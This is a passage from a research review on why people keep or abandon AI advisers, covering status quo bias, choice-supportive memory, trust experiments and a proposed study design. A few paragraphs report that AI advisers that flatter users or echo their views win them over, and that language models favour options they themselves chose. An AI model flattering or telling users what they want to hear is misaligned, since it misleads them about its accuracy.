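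The people who stayed with the worse option may not have been biased. Ashby and Teodorescu picked these ten choices because enough choices remained for a switch to the better option to recover even the highest switching cost. With a difference of 6 points and a cost of 20, that takes four choices. But this calculation assumes that people knew which option was better. Exploring to find out cost 20 points to try the other option and 20 more to return if it proved worse.

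The swap made it even harder to know which option was better. Suppose someone had settled on an option that paid about 25 points, and its payoff suddenly fell to about 13. The drop was a reason to look around, but the other option had also paid about 13 when she last tried it, so unless she suspected a swap, she had little reason to spend 20 points trying it again. Users of AI advisers can be in the same position. Someone who tried a rival adviser a year ago and found it worse may be wrong about how good it is now, even if her judgment was accurate at the time.

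Ashby and Teodorescu suggest that switching costs may have led people to explore too little at the start, or that people may have known the options' values but not worked out that switching would leave them better off in the long run. Their data do not show which explanation is right. A follow-up could show some participants the current average of each option. If those participants still stayed with the worse option when switching would leave them better off, not knowing the values could not explain their choice.

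### How people remember their choices

Choice-supportive bias affects how people remember their options after a decision. In an early experiment, Mather and Johnson had 162 younger and older adults choose between pairs of houses, job candidates, flights and blind dates, each described by a list of good and bad features. Half an hour or two days later, participants saw the features again, mixed with some new ones, and said which option each had belonged to or whether it was new. They tended to attribute good features to the option they had chosen and bad features to the one they had rejected.

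The review by Lind and colleagues divides such errors into four types. Suppose the analyst once chose between two advisers and now tries to remember how they compared. In misattribution, she links a real feature to the wrong option, for example by crediting her adviser with the clear explanations that the rejected one gave. An example of fact distortion is remembering her adviser's accuracy as 93% when it was 90%. In false memory, she remembers that her adviser came with a free training course that neither supplier offered. In selective forgetting, she remembers her adviser's strengths and the other's weaknesses better than her adviser's weaknesses and the other's strengths.

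Lind and colleagues find solid evidence for only one type of choice-supportive misremembering, misattribution, and mainly when people are shown the features and asked which option each came from. The evidence for the other three types, including selective forgetting, is much weaker. This limits how far the research applies to AI advisers, because someone who has worked with an adviser for a year relies less on a list of its features than on a general impression of how often it was right. Selectively forgetting the adviser's mistakes would probably distort that impression the most.

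*Memory attributions for choices* (Henkel and Mather, 2007) investigated what causes choice-supportive bias. People might pay more attention to an option's good points as they choose it. Or they might reason backward when they try to remember, thinking that because they chose this car, it was probably the one with the comfortable seats. The two explanations predict different results for people who are wrong about which option they chose.

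In the first experiment, 80 students made five choices and took a memory test two days later. Fifty of them misremembered at least one choice, and their memories favored the option they thought they had chosen. In the second, the researchers waited a week and then reminded students of their choices, but half of the reminders counted in the analysis were false. The 48 students who accepted the reminders favored the option they believed they had chosen about as much after false reminders as after true ones, averaging 0.50 and 0.47 on a scale where zero means no favoritism. They also favored that option when assigning features that had not appeared in either description.

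Neither greater attention at the time of choosing nor a real difference in how well the options suited the students can explain those results, since they favored options they had actually rejected. The false memories also seemed convincing, because students rated features that fitted their supposed choice as more vivid than features that did not. A user's confidence that her adviser has served her well is therefore weak evidence that it has. Written records of the adviser's predictions and their outcomes would avoid this problem if she consulted them.

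None of these memory experiments asked people to choose again, so they did not measure whether people keep their earlier choice. Overly favorable memories of an option could lead people to keep a poor one, but the size of that effect is unknown.

### Chosen and assigned options

The memory bias appears to depend on who made the choice. Lind and colleagues review an experiment in which 94 students considered pairs of houses, roommates and cars. Half of the students chose an option from each pair, and the researchers assigned the other half one option from each. About 45 minutes later, the students who had chosen showed the usual bias. Those assigned an option showed none, and if anything their memories slightly favored the option they had not received. They linked more of the features they had seen to their assigned option, but these included bad features as well as good ones.

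Benney and Henkel's experiment, described in the same review, added a third group. Among 172 adults, some chose freely, some received an option, and some received one that they believed the researchers had selected in their best interest. The last group showed about as much bias as those who chose freely. Together with the results from the false reminders, this suggests that people favor an option when they have a reason to think it was the better one, such as having picked it themselves, rather than automatically favoring whatever they have.

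If choice-supportive bias carries over to AI advisers, workers should remember an adviser as better than it was if they chose it themselves, but not if their employer simply assigned it. The difference could shrink if the employer tells workers that it carefully selected the adviser to suit their work. Workers who helped test the candidates or vote on them may also feel that they chose the adviser.

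The person most prone to choice-supportive bias may also have the most power to keep an AI adviser. In many companies, the manager who selects the adviser later decides whether to renew the contract. Having chosen it, she has a reason to remember it favorably. The staff who see its mistakes every day don't have that reason, but they also have no authority over the renewal. A company could reduce the risk by asking someone who took no part in the original choice to review the adviser.

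People who pick their own adviser tend to pick one that suits them, so their higher opinion of it may be accurate. Simply comparing them with workers who were assigned an adviser would therefore be a poor test of bias. A better experiment would let some workers choose between two advisers, randomly assign one to each of the others, and have every adviser make the same number of mistakes. After a few weeks, the researchers could measure the memory bias by asking everyone to estimate how often their adviser had been right, and measure retention by offering everyone a replacement.

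Workers who were assigned an adviser could still show status quo bias, which does not depend on having made the choice. An employee might remember her adviser's faults accurately and still be reluctant to give it up.

### Language models that favor their own choices

AI agents may increasingly choose which AI systems to consult, so it matters whether they also favor their earlier choices. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, tested 19 language models of the 2024 generation, which newer models have since replaced. They first repeated Henkel and Mather's memory test with 17 models, most of which were more likely to credit good features to the option they had chosen, even though the full descriptions were still in the conversation. Within a model family, larger models generally showed less of this bias.

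The researchers then designed a test that did not depend on memory. A model chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits, all randomly assigned. The model then explained what the neutral traits said about each candidate, and another model scored the explanations from −5 for unfavorable to 5 for favorable. All 19 models interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavorably, while most interpreted the chosen candidate's neutrally or favorably. When 284 university-educated people did the same task, they averaged 2.11 for their chosen candidate and −2.17 for the other, a larger gap than many of the models showed.

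In one comparison, changing the instructions from saying that a candidate "was chosen" to saying that it "was chosen by you" widened the gap between the two candidates' scores from 3.9 to 5.8 points. In the human experiments, people's memories also favored whatever they believed they had chosen.

Zhuang and colleagues measured how models described their choices but did not test whether the models would keep a worse option when a better one appeared. Their results still suggest a precaution for a company whose AI agent selects its advisers. To compare the current adviser with a new one, the company can give their records to a separate agent without saying which adviser is in use or who picked it.

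## Experiments in which people choose between advisers

Some experiments come closer to the question by letting people choose who advises, supports or decides for them. Most offer a choice between a human and an AI system rather than between two AI advisers, and few last longer than one session. In several, people favored the option they had tried first or already had, but in others a little experience reversed their initial preference.

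### How one conversation affects the next choice

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied emotional support, not advice on decisions. In two of their experiments, Americans recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned each person one of the two at random, regardless of that choice. After a five-minute text conversation, participants chose a partner for a future occasion. Among the 944 people in the analysis, 70% of those who had talked with the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked with a human. The gap appeared whichever partner people had first chosen.

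The group sizes in the paper suggest that this result is more complicated than persistence. In the group that talked with the AI, 68% had chosen it beforehand, and that share hardly changed. In the group that talked with a human, the share choosing an AI fell from 62% to 46%. Most of the gap therefore came from people who tried talking to a stranger and became more willing to do it again. They also rated their human partners as much less judgmental than they had expected. The before-and-after figures are less secure than the comparison between groups, because the first question concerned a particular experience and the second concerned a future one. Still, they fit a simple explanation that doesn't require bias, the exploration problem, in which people learn only about the partner they try.

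The same experiments come close to testing choice-supportive bias. People rated the AI conversation above the human one on empathy and enjoyment only if they had chosen the AI. A language model gave the chatbot's messages similar empathy scores whether or not the person had chosen it, so people who had chosen the AI seem to have judged similar conversations more generously. However, the people who chose the AI already believed that it was less judgmental than a human and gave better advice, and their ratings may reflect that belief instead of the choice itself. Choosing a human also made no reliable difference to how people rated a human partner, which is hard to explain if people generally favor whatever they chose. Participants gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so the experiments did not test memory.

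Shi and colleagues also ran a longer study with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People could choose an AI, a human, or both to discuss personal issues with. Over the study, the share choosing an AI rose from 25% to 32%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82% to 77%. The share choosing an AI rose by about 12 percentage points among people assigned to personal topics and about 10 points among those free to discuss anything, but fell by about one point among those assigned to non-personal topics. A month of familiarity therefore did not lead people to favor the AI for personal matters unless they had used it for something similar.

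*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) cites the same changes as evidence of path dependence, in which early choices raise the threshold for switching to an alternative. The month-long study did not measure this threshold, because everyone used the same chatbot and could not switch to another. To test whether experience raises the threshold, researchers would need to offer alternatives ranging from slightly better to much better and see whether experienced users required a larger improvement than new users before switching.

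### Defaults and conventional choices

In *Worse Than Human?* (2022), law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch ran a cleaner test of whether people favor the current option. They surveyed about 4,000 people online, asking each to imagine awaiting a decision on whether they would win a coffee shop gift card, get a bank loan, join a clinical trial or pay a traffic fine. The researchers randomly assigned either a human or an algorithm as the initial decision-maker. They then described the cost, speed and accuracy of both, and asked participants whether they wanted to stay with the initial decision-maker or switch to the other.

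Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* summarizes the results, which show a clear effect of the starting point. Of the people who started with an algorithm, 62% kept it. Of those who started with a human, 58% stayed and 42% switched to the algorithm. Starting with the algorithm therefore raised its share by 20 percentage points. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations, which come mostly from questions about money and jobs, give a gap of 17 points, so the bias toward keeping the starting option seems to be about as strong when one of the options is an algorithm.

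Good information weakened the effect. When people started with an error-prone human and could switch to an algorithm that made few errors, 72% switched. Some of the other 28% may have had a reason to stay, since the algorithm could also be slower or cost more. Participants had known about their decision-maker for only a minute or so and had never seen it work, so the survey leaves out most of what makes an old adviser hard to leave. The human or algorithm would also make the decision rather than give advice.

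The economists Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and a colleague studied how people decide, over repeated choices, whether to delegate to an algorithm. According to a short summary from TWI Kreuzlingen, a Swiss economics institute, participants decided over several rounds whether to choose between lotteries themselves or let an algorithm choose, much as an investor might use an automated financial adviser. One algorithm picked the lottery with the highest average payoff, and most people were willing to delegate to it from the start. Fewer people delegated to another algorithm, which tried to pick what each person would have chosen, based on their earlier choices, while avoiding clearly poor options.

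People mostly stuck to their first decision about whether to delegate to an algorithm. A payoff of zero made them more likely to stop delegating, but only when the algorithm imitated their preferences. This may have been sensible, because a zero might suggest that such an algorithm has their preferences wrong, whereas it is just bad luck if the algorithm always picks the highest average payoff. The summary gives no sample size or percentages, so it is unclear how strong the persistence was. Repeating a good first choice is also weak evidence of bias.

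People may also forgive an adviser's mistakes more readily when that adviser is the conventional choice. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, gave 1,199 Americans one of two invented cases. In one, a college deciding how to screen applicants tests either a human admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications. The one tested misses 16 of the 30 students who never graduated. In the other, a human or an algorithm misses 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. The researchers also varied whether the human or the algorithm was the conventional option. The table shows how many participants still recommended the human or algorithm that had made the mistakes over an untested alternative.

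| What made the mistakes | Its status | Still recommended for admissions | Still recommended for loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Conventional | 55% | 48% |
| Human | Alternative | 18% | 7% |
| Algorithm | Conventional | 19% | 31% |
| Algorithm | Alternative | 11% | 6% |

Being conventional helped both, but it helped the human more. It had a much smaller effect on how serious and worrying the mistakes seemed (0.1 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale). Participants apparently thought the conventional option's mistakes were nearly as bad but were less willing to replace it for making them.

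Some of that reluctance may be reasonable. Tariq and colleagues described the conventional option as used for 10 years, chosen by 85% of the industry, and essential to keeping the whole system running. A long history and wide use are evidence of quality, and something the system depends on is probably expensive to replace. An experiment that gave these details one at a time could show which of them mattered. The table also shows that being conventional gave an option only limited protection. When a conventional algorithm had visibly failed, 81% of participants in the admissions case and 69% in the loudspeaker case chose an untested human instead. These participants were outsiders judging an imaginary organization, though, and had no routine of their own to give up.

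### When experience overturns a preference

*Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies in which 1,351 participants chose repeatedly between lotteries without knowing the odds. In four of the studies, they had two advisers who sometimes disagreed. The human advice came from people who had already played, and it tended to favor the lottery that paid more most of the time, even when that lottery paid less on average. The algorithms recommended either the lottery with the higher average payoff or the one that paid more most of the time.

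Participants often changed their initial preference for a human or an algorithm with experience. They moved toward whichever adviser favored the lottery that was better most of the time, though that adviser would not always earn them more. This pattern depended on how easily they could tell which adviser was better most of the time.

The difference could be expensive for someone choosing between AI advisers. Suppose a new adviser saves the analyst $10 compared with the old one on nine orders out of ten, but costs her an extra $200 on the tenth. Using it loses her $110 on every ten orders, but if she learns as these participants did, she will switch because it is usually better. People could therefore be too quick to leave an adviser that mainly prevents rare disasters, and could stay for years with one that is usually right but occasionally ruinous. A company would avoid this mistake by reviewing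 its advisers by total cost rather than by how often each one was right.

The participants started with two advisers and no history with either, so they had no current adviser to leave. The same is true of the participants in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), but the experiments help to explain what people need in order to learn. The 975 participants played a trust game. In each round, one player, the selector, had 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. If given, the points tripled, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question and read their replies. In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

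In the first experiment, selectors did not know which candidates were bots. The bots returned about 19 points on average and the humans about 11, but selectors chose humans 45% of the time and bots 41% of the time, and kept their points in the remaining rounds. The bots were easy to spot because their messages were two and a half times as long as the humans'. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have found a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. Selectors seem not to have noticed this difference, and they attributed some of the bots' higher returns to human candidates.

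In the later experiments, each candidate had a label. Selectors avoided the bots at first, but the labels let them track how each kind of partner behaved, and they came to prefer the bots. So people overcame an initial dislike of AI by seeing results, as long as they knew which kind of partner had produced them. Some users of AI advisers lack that information. If an office program sends each question to a different model without naming it, its users are in much the same position as the selectors in the first experiment, and they may learn little about which model to keep, even after a year of use.

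Jiang and colleagues designed their games to study how partnerships start rather than how they last. Selectors met new candidates each round, so they could learn only about humans and bots in general. A person who switches from a familiar adviser has to give up one she knows well, and the games do not show whether she would learn about its rivals as quickly.

### Going back to doing it oneself

Good results do not always make people want to keep an AI system. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of 10 rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps the money they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it.

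In one version, 90 people had to pick one of five simple agents to play for them. For example, one agent contributed 4 units every round, and another contributed only when the rest of the group had given enough. In another version, 48 people customized an agent by setting its first contribution, a threshold for the group's contributions, and how much it would give when the group was above, at or below that threshold. The agents then played while the participants watched. Groups that used agents reached the target about 87% of the time, compared with 67% for groups that played directly. With only 8 to 15 groups in each version, that difference could easily be due to chance.

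Afterward, the researchers asked whether people would use an agent again or play for themselves. Most preferred to play, although a larger share of those who had customized their agent would use one again. If people favored whatever they had used last, they would have kept the agents, but one game in a laboratory is probably too little to outweigh a lifetime of making one's own decisions. People may also have chosen to play because it is more fun than watching, not because they disliked the agent. The agents also took over the game completely instead of giving advice.

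The effect of customizing is more relevant, because people who use an AI adviser for a long time often write instructions for it and adjust its settings. They may value the customized adviser because it does what they want, and also because they made it. In *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a qualitative study of people who had customized an AI for support and companionship, some participants felt more attached to the AI afterward, and a sense of ownership often made them value it more. Several also trusted its answers more because they had set its tone, values or sources. That trust could be reasonable, or it could come from a flattering view of their own choices.

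Researchers could easily separate these explanations by letting people customize an adviser, then offering them a better one with all their settings already copied across. Somebody who wanted only the settings would have no reason to stay, so if people still kept the old adviser, ownership would be a better explanation than fit. The game cannot separate them because the researchers asked a hypothetical question and had few participants, mostly university students. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) explain in an earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, that COVID-19 prevented them from running more sessions with customized agents.

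### Choosing among several AI advisers

Only a few experiments offer more than one AI adviser. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people in the US and Britain filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read three advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. The "fully aligned" adviser recommended the option the person's values favored and gave reasons that fit those values. The "decision-aligned" adviser recommended the same option for different reasons. The "reason-aligned" adviser appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

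When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a dilemma, they picked the reason-aligned one about 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. They may have wanted a sympathetic adviser who would still challenge them. Some may also have agreed with its recommendation, because the researchers inferred the "favored" option from the questionnaire and people do not always act on their highest-scoring value.

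When participants then considered the same advisers for new tasks, their preference shifted from the reason-aligned adviser toward the fully aligned one, though they did not consistently favor either. They were also warier of advisers with more control. They chose no adviser 12% of the time when the task was consultation and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

This makes it harder to say what counts as a better adviser. A user who keeps her old AI system for talking through problems and picks a new one to send emails for her may be making two good decisions. But as AI systems take on more work, people may also mistakenly keep using one they chose when it only gave advice. Park and colleagues did not test this. Their participants had no current adviser and had seen equal amounts of all three, and the new tasks were hypothetical.

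People can also choose between advisers one answer at a time. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. The researchers looked at cases where a team revised its answer, had a real choice to make, and had at least one correct answer available, excluding those where the team adopted an answer that both systems had given. In 75% of the remaining cases, the team relied on its own knowledge of the subject, and it was right 91% of the time. Teams relied on the AI systems' explanations in 10% of cases, on how confident a system was in about 4%, and on a model's reputation in about 4%.

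The teams probably used their own knowledge on the questions they found easier, so the 91% is not proof that this method is best. The study also measured reliance on individual answers, not retention. But it suggests that loyalty to one adviser matters most where people cannot judge the answers themselves. Someone who knows the subject can take the better answer from either system, but the analyst can't tell from a prediction whether a delivery will be late, so she has to rely on her beliefs about the adviser.

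### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have had people work with one AI adviser for weeks and then offered them a better one. The best evidence of status quo bias is therefore the Brookings survey, in which people had only just encountered the current option. No published experiment appears to have tested how people remember the AI advisers they chose and rejected, so there is no direct evidence of choice-supportive memory of AI advisers.

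*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared people who had used an AI once with people who had used one for a month. It included a behavioral measure of attachment, which was whether participants chose to take extra time to say goodbye to the AI at the end. The odds that they did so were about twice as high after a month. This suggests that attachment grows with use, but participants were not offered a rival AI, so none of them had to choose between attachment and better performance.

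A suitable experiment could give people a forecasting task like the analyst's and pay them a small amount for each correct decision. It would vary whether people chose their first adviser, how long they used it, and whether switching to another cost anything.

People tend to choose an adviser that suits them, so an experiment on the effect of choosing needs to control for preference. Participants could first briefly try two equally accurate advisers and say which they prefer. Half would then get their preferred adviser, and the other half would get one by coin toss. Researchers should compare the first half with those in the second half who happened to get their preferred adviser, because these groups differ only in whether their choice had any effect.

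Dropouts can bias a comparison between long and short use of an adviser. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the month-long study by Shi and colleagues, only 981 reached the final analysis. If half of the participants had to take part for a month and the other half for only a day, the long-use group would contain unusually persistent people, who might keep an adviser longer anyway. Everyone should therefore take part for four weeks, with the short-use group making its forecasts unaided until it receives an adviser on the last day.

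Participants would then be offered a new adviser. If the old adviser is right 80% of the time, the new one is right 85% of the time, and 200 decisions remain, participants who follow the advice would get about 10 more decisions right by changing. Half of the participants could change for free, and the other half would pay the value of three correct decisions, so changing would be worthwhile for both groups. Before choosing, everyone would see how both advisers had done on the same cases, including where each tends to fail, and would practice with the new one. A pilot study could establish how much practice is enough to remove the transition loss. Participants could also reject both advisers and work alone.

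An experiment could make switching require effort instead of money. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants had a recommendation from a company's AI and could get another from a personal AI by typing a code within a time limit. The codes lengthened from four characters to ten, while the time limit fell from 10 seconds to 8. Typing a code is more like the nuisance of setting up new software than losing points is. However, all participants got the codes in the same order, which mixes the effect of effort with the effect of experience. A new experiment should assign the level of effort at random.

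Participants would have to take the memory test before seeing the advisers' records. They would estimate how often each of the first two advisers had been right, for comparison with the actual rates, and say which adviser had shown a particular feature, such as giving reasons or admitting doubt. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) uses a test of this kind on language models, with "none" as a possible answer and a confidence rating for each item, and it would work equally well on people. Half of the participants should skip the test, since taking it might affect what people choose.

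The experiment would also need a comparison group that had practiced equally with the old and new advisers and had neither as its current adviser. The expected results would then differ depending on why people stay with their current adviser.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Sensible response to switching costs | Almost everyone changes, even those who have to pay |
| Status quo bias | More people pick the old adviser than in the comparison group, even when changing is free |
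| Choice-supportive bias | Choosers overestimate the old adviser's accuracy and keep it more often than people who got their preferred adviser by luck |
| Habit or attachment | People who used the old adviser for four weeks keep it more often than those who used it for a day |

These explanations could also combine. For example, people might misremember an adviser only if they both chose it and used it for a long time.

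The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Suppose 40% of the long-use group and 30% of the short-use group keep the old adviser. By the usual standards, detecting that difference takes about 700 people, 350 in each group. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the study by Shi and colleagues, researchers would have to enroll about 1,800. Testing whether two causes strengthen each other takes roughly four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

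A company could run a simpler version of such an experiment when it introduces a better adviser. It would make the new adviser the default for a random half of its staff, keep the old one as the default for the rest, and let everyone switch with one click. Because the halves are random, each adviser should suit both halves equally well. If more people end up with the new adviser in the half that started with it, the difference is the effect of the default. Some of that effect would come from people who never noticed that they could switch, so the company should also ask staff whether they knew they could.

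## Experiments on whether people notice a poor adviser

Even when switching takes one click, staff who cannot tell that their adviser is poor have no reason to switch. Several experiments have tested whether people can tell. They measured reliance, trust or the choice between two advisers after brief use, and none followed long-term users to see whether they left their adviser.

### Five conversations with a wrong adviser

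Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with more than 900 decision-makers. Each person first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's original answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

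The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | AI always right before | AI right half the time | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Person was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Person was sure and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Person was sure and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
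| 4 | Person was sure, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

The third experiment gives the best evidence on feedback because it assigned feedback at random. With feedback, people followed the AI far more often if it had been right before. Without feedback, they were slightly more likely to follow an AI that had always been wrong, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The AI's record probably didn't affect whether they followed it.

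In the third experiment, the AI was wrong in the fifth conversation regardless of its record. Two-thirds of the people who had seen it be right four times gave up a correct answer they had been sure of, so a high percentage in this table does not mean good judgment. People learned from the feedback how reliable the AI had been, but not how to spot its next mistake.

Even people who received feedback did not always act on it. In the first experiment, those who had seen the AI be wrong all four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its next answer. They were unsure of their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The rest of the effect suggests that a fluent argument can outweigh a bad record when people know little themselves.

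Trust also began high. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people adopted the AI's answer when it disagreed with them in the first conversation, compared with 50% of those talking to a human adviser. After the AI had given four correct answers, the share was 90%, which was not reliably higher. It fell to 55% when the AI had been right only half the time. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, reliance did not steadily rise or fall over the first four conversations. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in AI advisers rather than gain it, and that they lose it only when they see evidence of errors.

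Some of the results suggest that a good record can build trust too. The 83% figure came from first conversations, and in most of them the AI was arguing for the right answer, which made it easier to believe. A more closely matched comparison shows a rise from 74% to 90%. In the third experiment, people followed the always-right AI 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without it. Even if trust starts high on questions people are unsure of, it may still have room to grow on questions where they have a firm opinion.

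People without feedback did notice some errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But this doubt did not last into the fifth conversation. In the second experiment, people without feedback also rated the always-right AI as making fewer errors than the always-wrong one, though they relied on both equally. A user might therefore follow an adviser's recommendations while thinking poorly of it, and might leave if offered another. Jones and colleagues did not test whether users would leave, because they offered no other adviser.

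The conversations were also short, averaging just over a minute in the first experiment, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. Real users have months to notice a pattern, but it is usually much less obvious. The analyst choosing between advisers that are right on 900 and 940 orders out of 1,000 faces a far harder comparison than participants whose adviser was always right or always wrong.

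### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Without feedback, people may judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested this in nine experiments at the University of Oxford and analyzed data from 360 people. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, or answered questions about the dates of historical events. They worked with one computerized adviser and then another, and afterward chose which to hear from on each question. The table shows how often they picked the adviser named first.

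| Choice of adviser | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeable or less agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate or agreeable | 54% | 49% | 83% |

The figures from 45% to 54% are not reliably different from an even split. Without feedback, people leaned toward advisers who agreed with them, but not when the alternative was a clearly more accurate adviser. In that case, people had strong individual preferences that don't show in the average. Some always chose the accurate adviser, and others always chose the one who agreed with them. With feedback, most people chose the more accurate adviser.

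These experiments come closer to the question of changing advisers than those of Jones and colleagues, because people could choose. However, participants had equal practice with both advisers and could move between them freely, so the experiments measured which adviser people selected rather than whether they would keep one they already had.

Agreement is a fair sign of accuracy when the user is better than chance and her mistakes are independent of the adviser's. If she is right on a share p of two-option questions and the adviser is right on a share a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

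Agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

In the dots task, participants were right 71% of the time on their own, so an adviser with 80% accuracy agreed with them on about 63% of questions and one with 60% accuracy on about 54%. In the dates task, participants were right only 59% of the time, and a similar difference in accuracy changed agreement by only four points. A user who is guessing is right half the time, and every adviser agrees with her half the time, whatever its accuracy. Agreement is therefore least informative for the people who most need advice. This may be why participants without feedback preferred the more accurate adviser in the dots task but not in the dates task. Another possible reason is that they saw each adviser 60 times in the dots task and only 15 times in the dates task.

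Even a capable user learns slowly when she judges advisers only by how often they agree with her. Suppose she is right 70% of the time and is comparing advisers with 80% and 85% accuracy. They would agree with her on 62% and 64% of decisions. The same sample-size calculation that gave about 900 decisions per adviser with outcome feedback gives about 9,100 with agreement alone. At 20 decisions a day, that would take about 15 months per adviser.

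Agreement is misleading when an adviser shapes its answers to suit the user. In one of the dots experiments, the agreeable adviser sided with participants 80% of the time whether they were right or wrong, so it was right only 63% of the time, less often than the participants themselves. They still chose it for 46% of questions over an adviser that was right 80% of the time. Conversational AI could also flatter users. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers whose opening message flattered people were more likely to win them over, although the researchers did not vary flattery at random.

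Shared mistakes are also misleading, and using an adviser for a long time could create them. If the analyst learned from her old adviser that a supplier is dependable, she and the adviser will both be wrong when that supplier becomes unreliable. A better adviser would disagree with both of them, and without feedback she might take the disagreement as a sign that the new adviser is worse. She would then keep the old one because she thought it was better, not because it was her current adviser or her own choice. No experiment seems to have tested this.

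### Beliefs that carry over from one task to another

A general-purpose AI adviser may also benefit from a reputation it earned on a different task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people each completed 30 trials with what appeared to be a single AI system. The tasks came in random order, and the researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for finding grammar errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. On each trial, people either answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

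People who ended one task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate began the next believing it was about 3 to 4 points more accurate. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems a little harsh, since participants had reason to think that a system good at one thing might be good at another. The belief still influenced their behavior, as people who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer. Similarly, an office worker who has seen an AI write excellent letters could keep using it for forecasts even though it makes them badly.

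Within each task, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, which gives the ideal change in a belief after new evidence. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen 10 cases. After one error, she has the equivalent of 7 right out of 11, so her estimate should fall to about 64%. If she updated at a typical participant's average rate, it would fall only to about 67%.

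That average combines two very different responses. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that 67% of the estimates did not change after feedback, while the rest moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule required. The second figure leaves out every unchanged estimate, which makes the changes look larger, so it does not show that those participants were nearly ideal learners. An unchanged estimate may reflect rounding, boredom or a change of mind too small to report. Estimates were more likely to change when the result was more surprising, so an error by a trusted adviser was more likely to change an estimate than another success was.

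### First impressions

The order in which errors appear can matter as well as their number. Before chatbots were in common use, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, labeled by a simulated AI classifier that was right on 19 of them. Some of the 111 people in the analysis saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first.

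The order in which people saw correct and incorrect labels affected only the experts, who had studied insects. Experts who saw correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Those who saw errors first had low trust throughout, and only 8 of 27 described their trust as rising when the system improved. Novices trusted the system in either order and overestimated its accuracy. Nourani and colleagues link this to automation bias, but novices also had little way of knowing which labels were wrong, while experts could use their knowledge much like outcome feedback.

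Later work suggests that first impressions matter, but it is unclear whether they affect whether people keep an adviser. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025), 42 computer science students received ratings and comments on a practice job interview, supposedly from an AI but actually produced by the researchers. Half of the students read that a graduate student had built a basic model, and the other half that Meta had built an advanced one. Students who read about the advanced model moved their own ratings closer to the AI's and were more willing to apply its advice. They did not report significantly more trust or willingness to use the system in future, but with only 21 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference.

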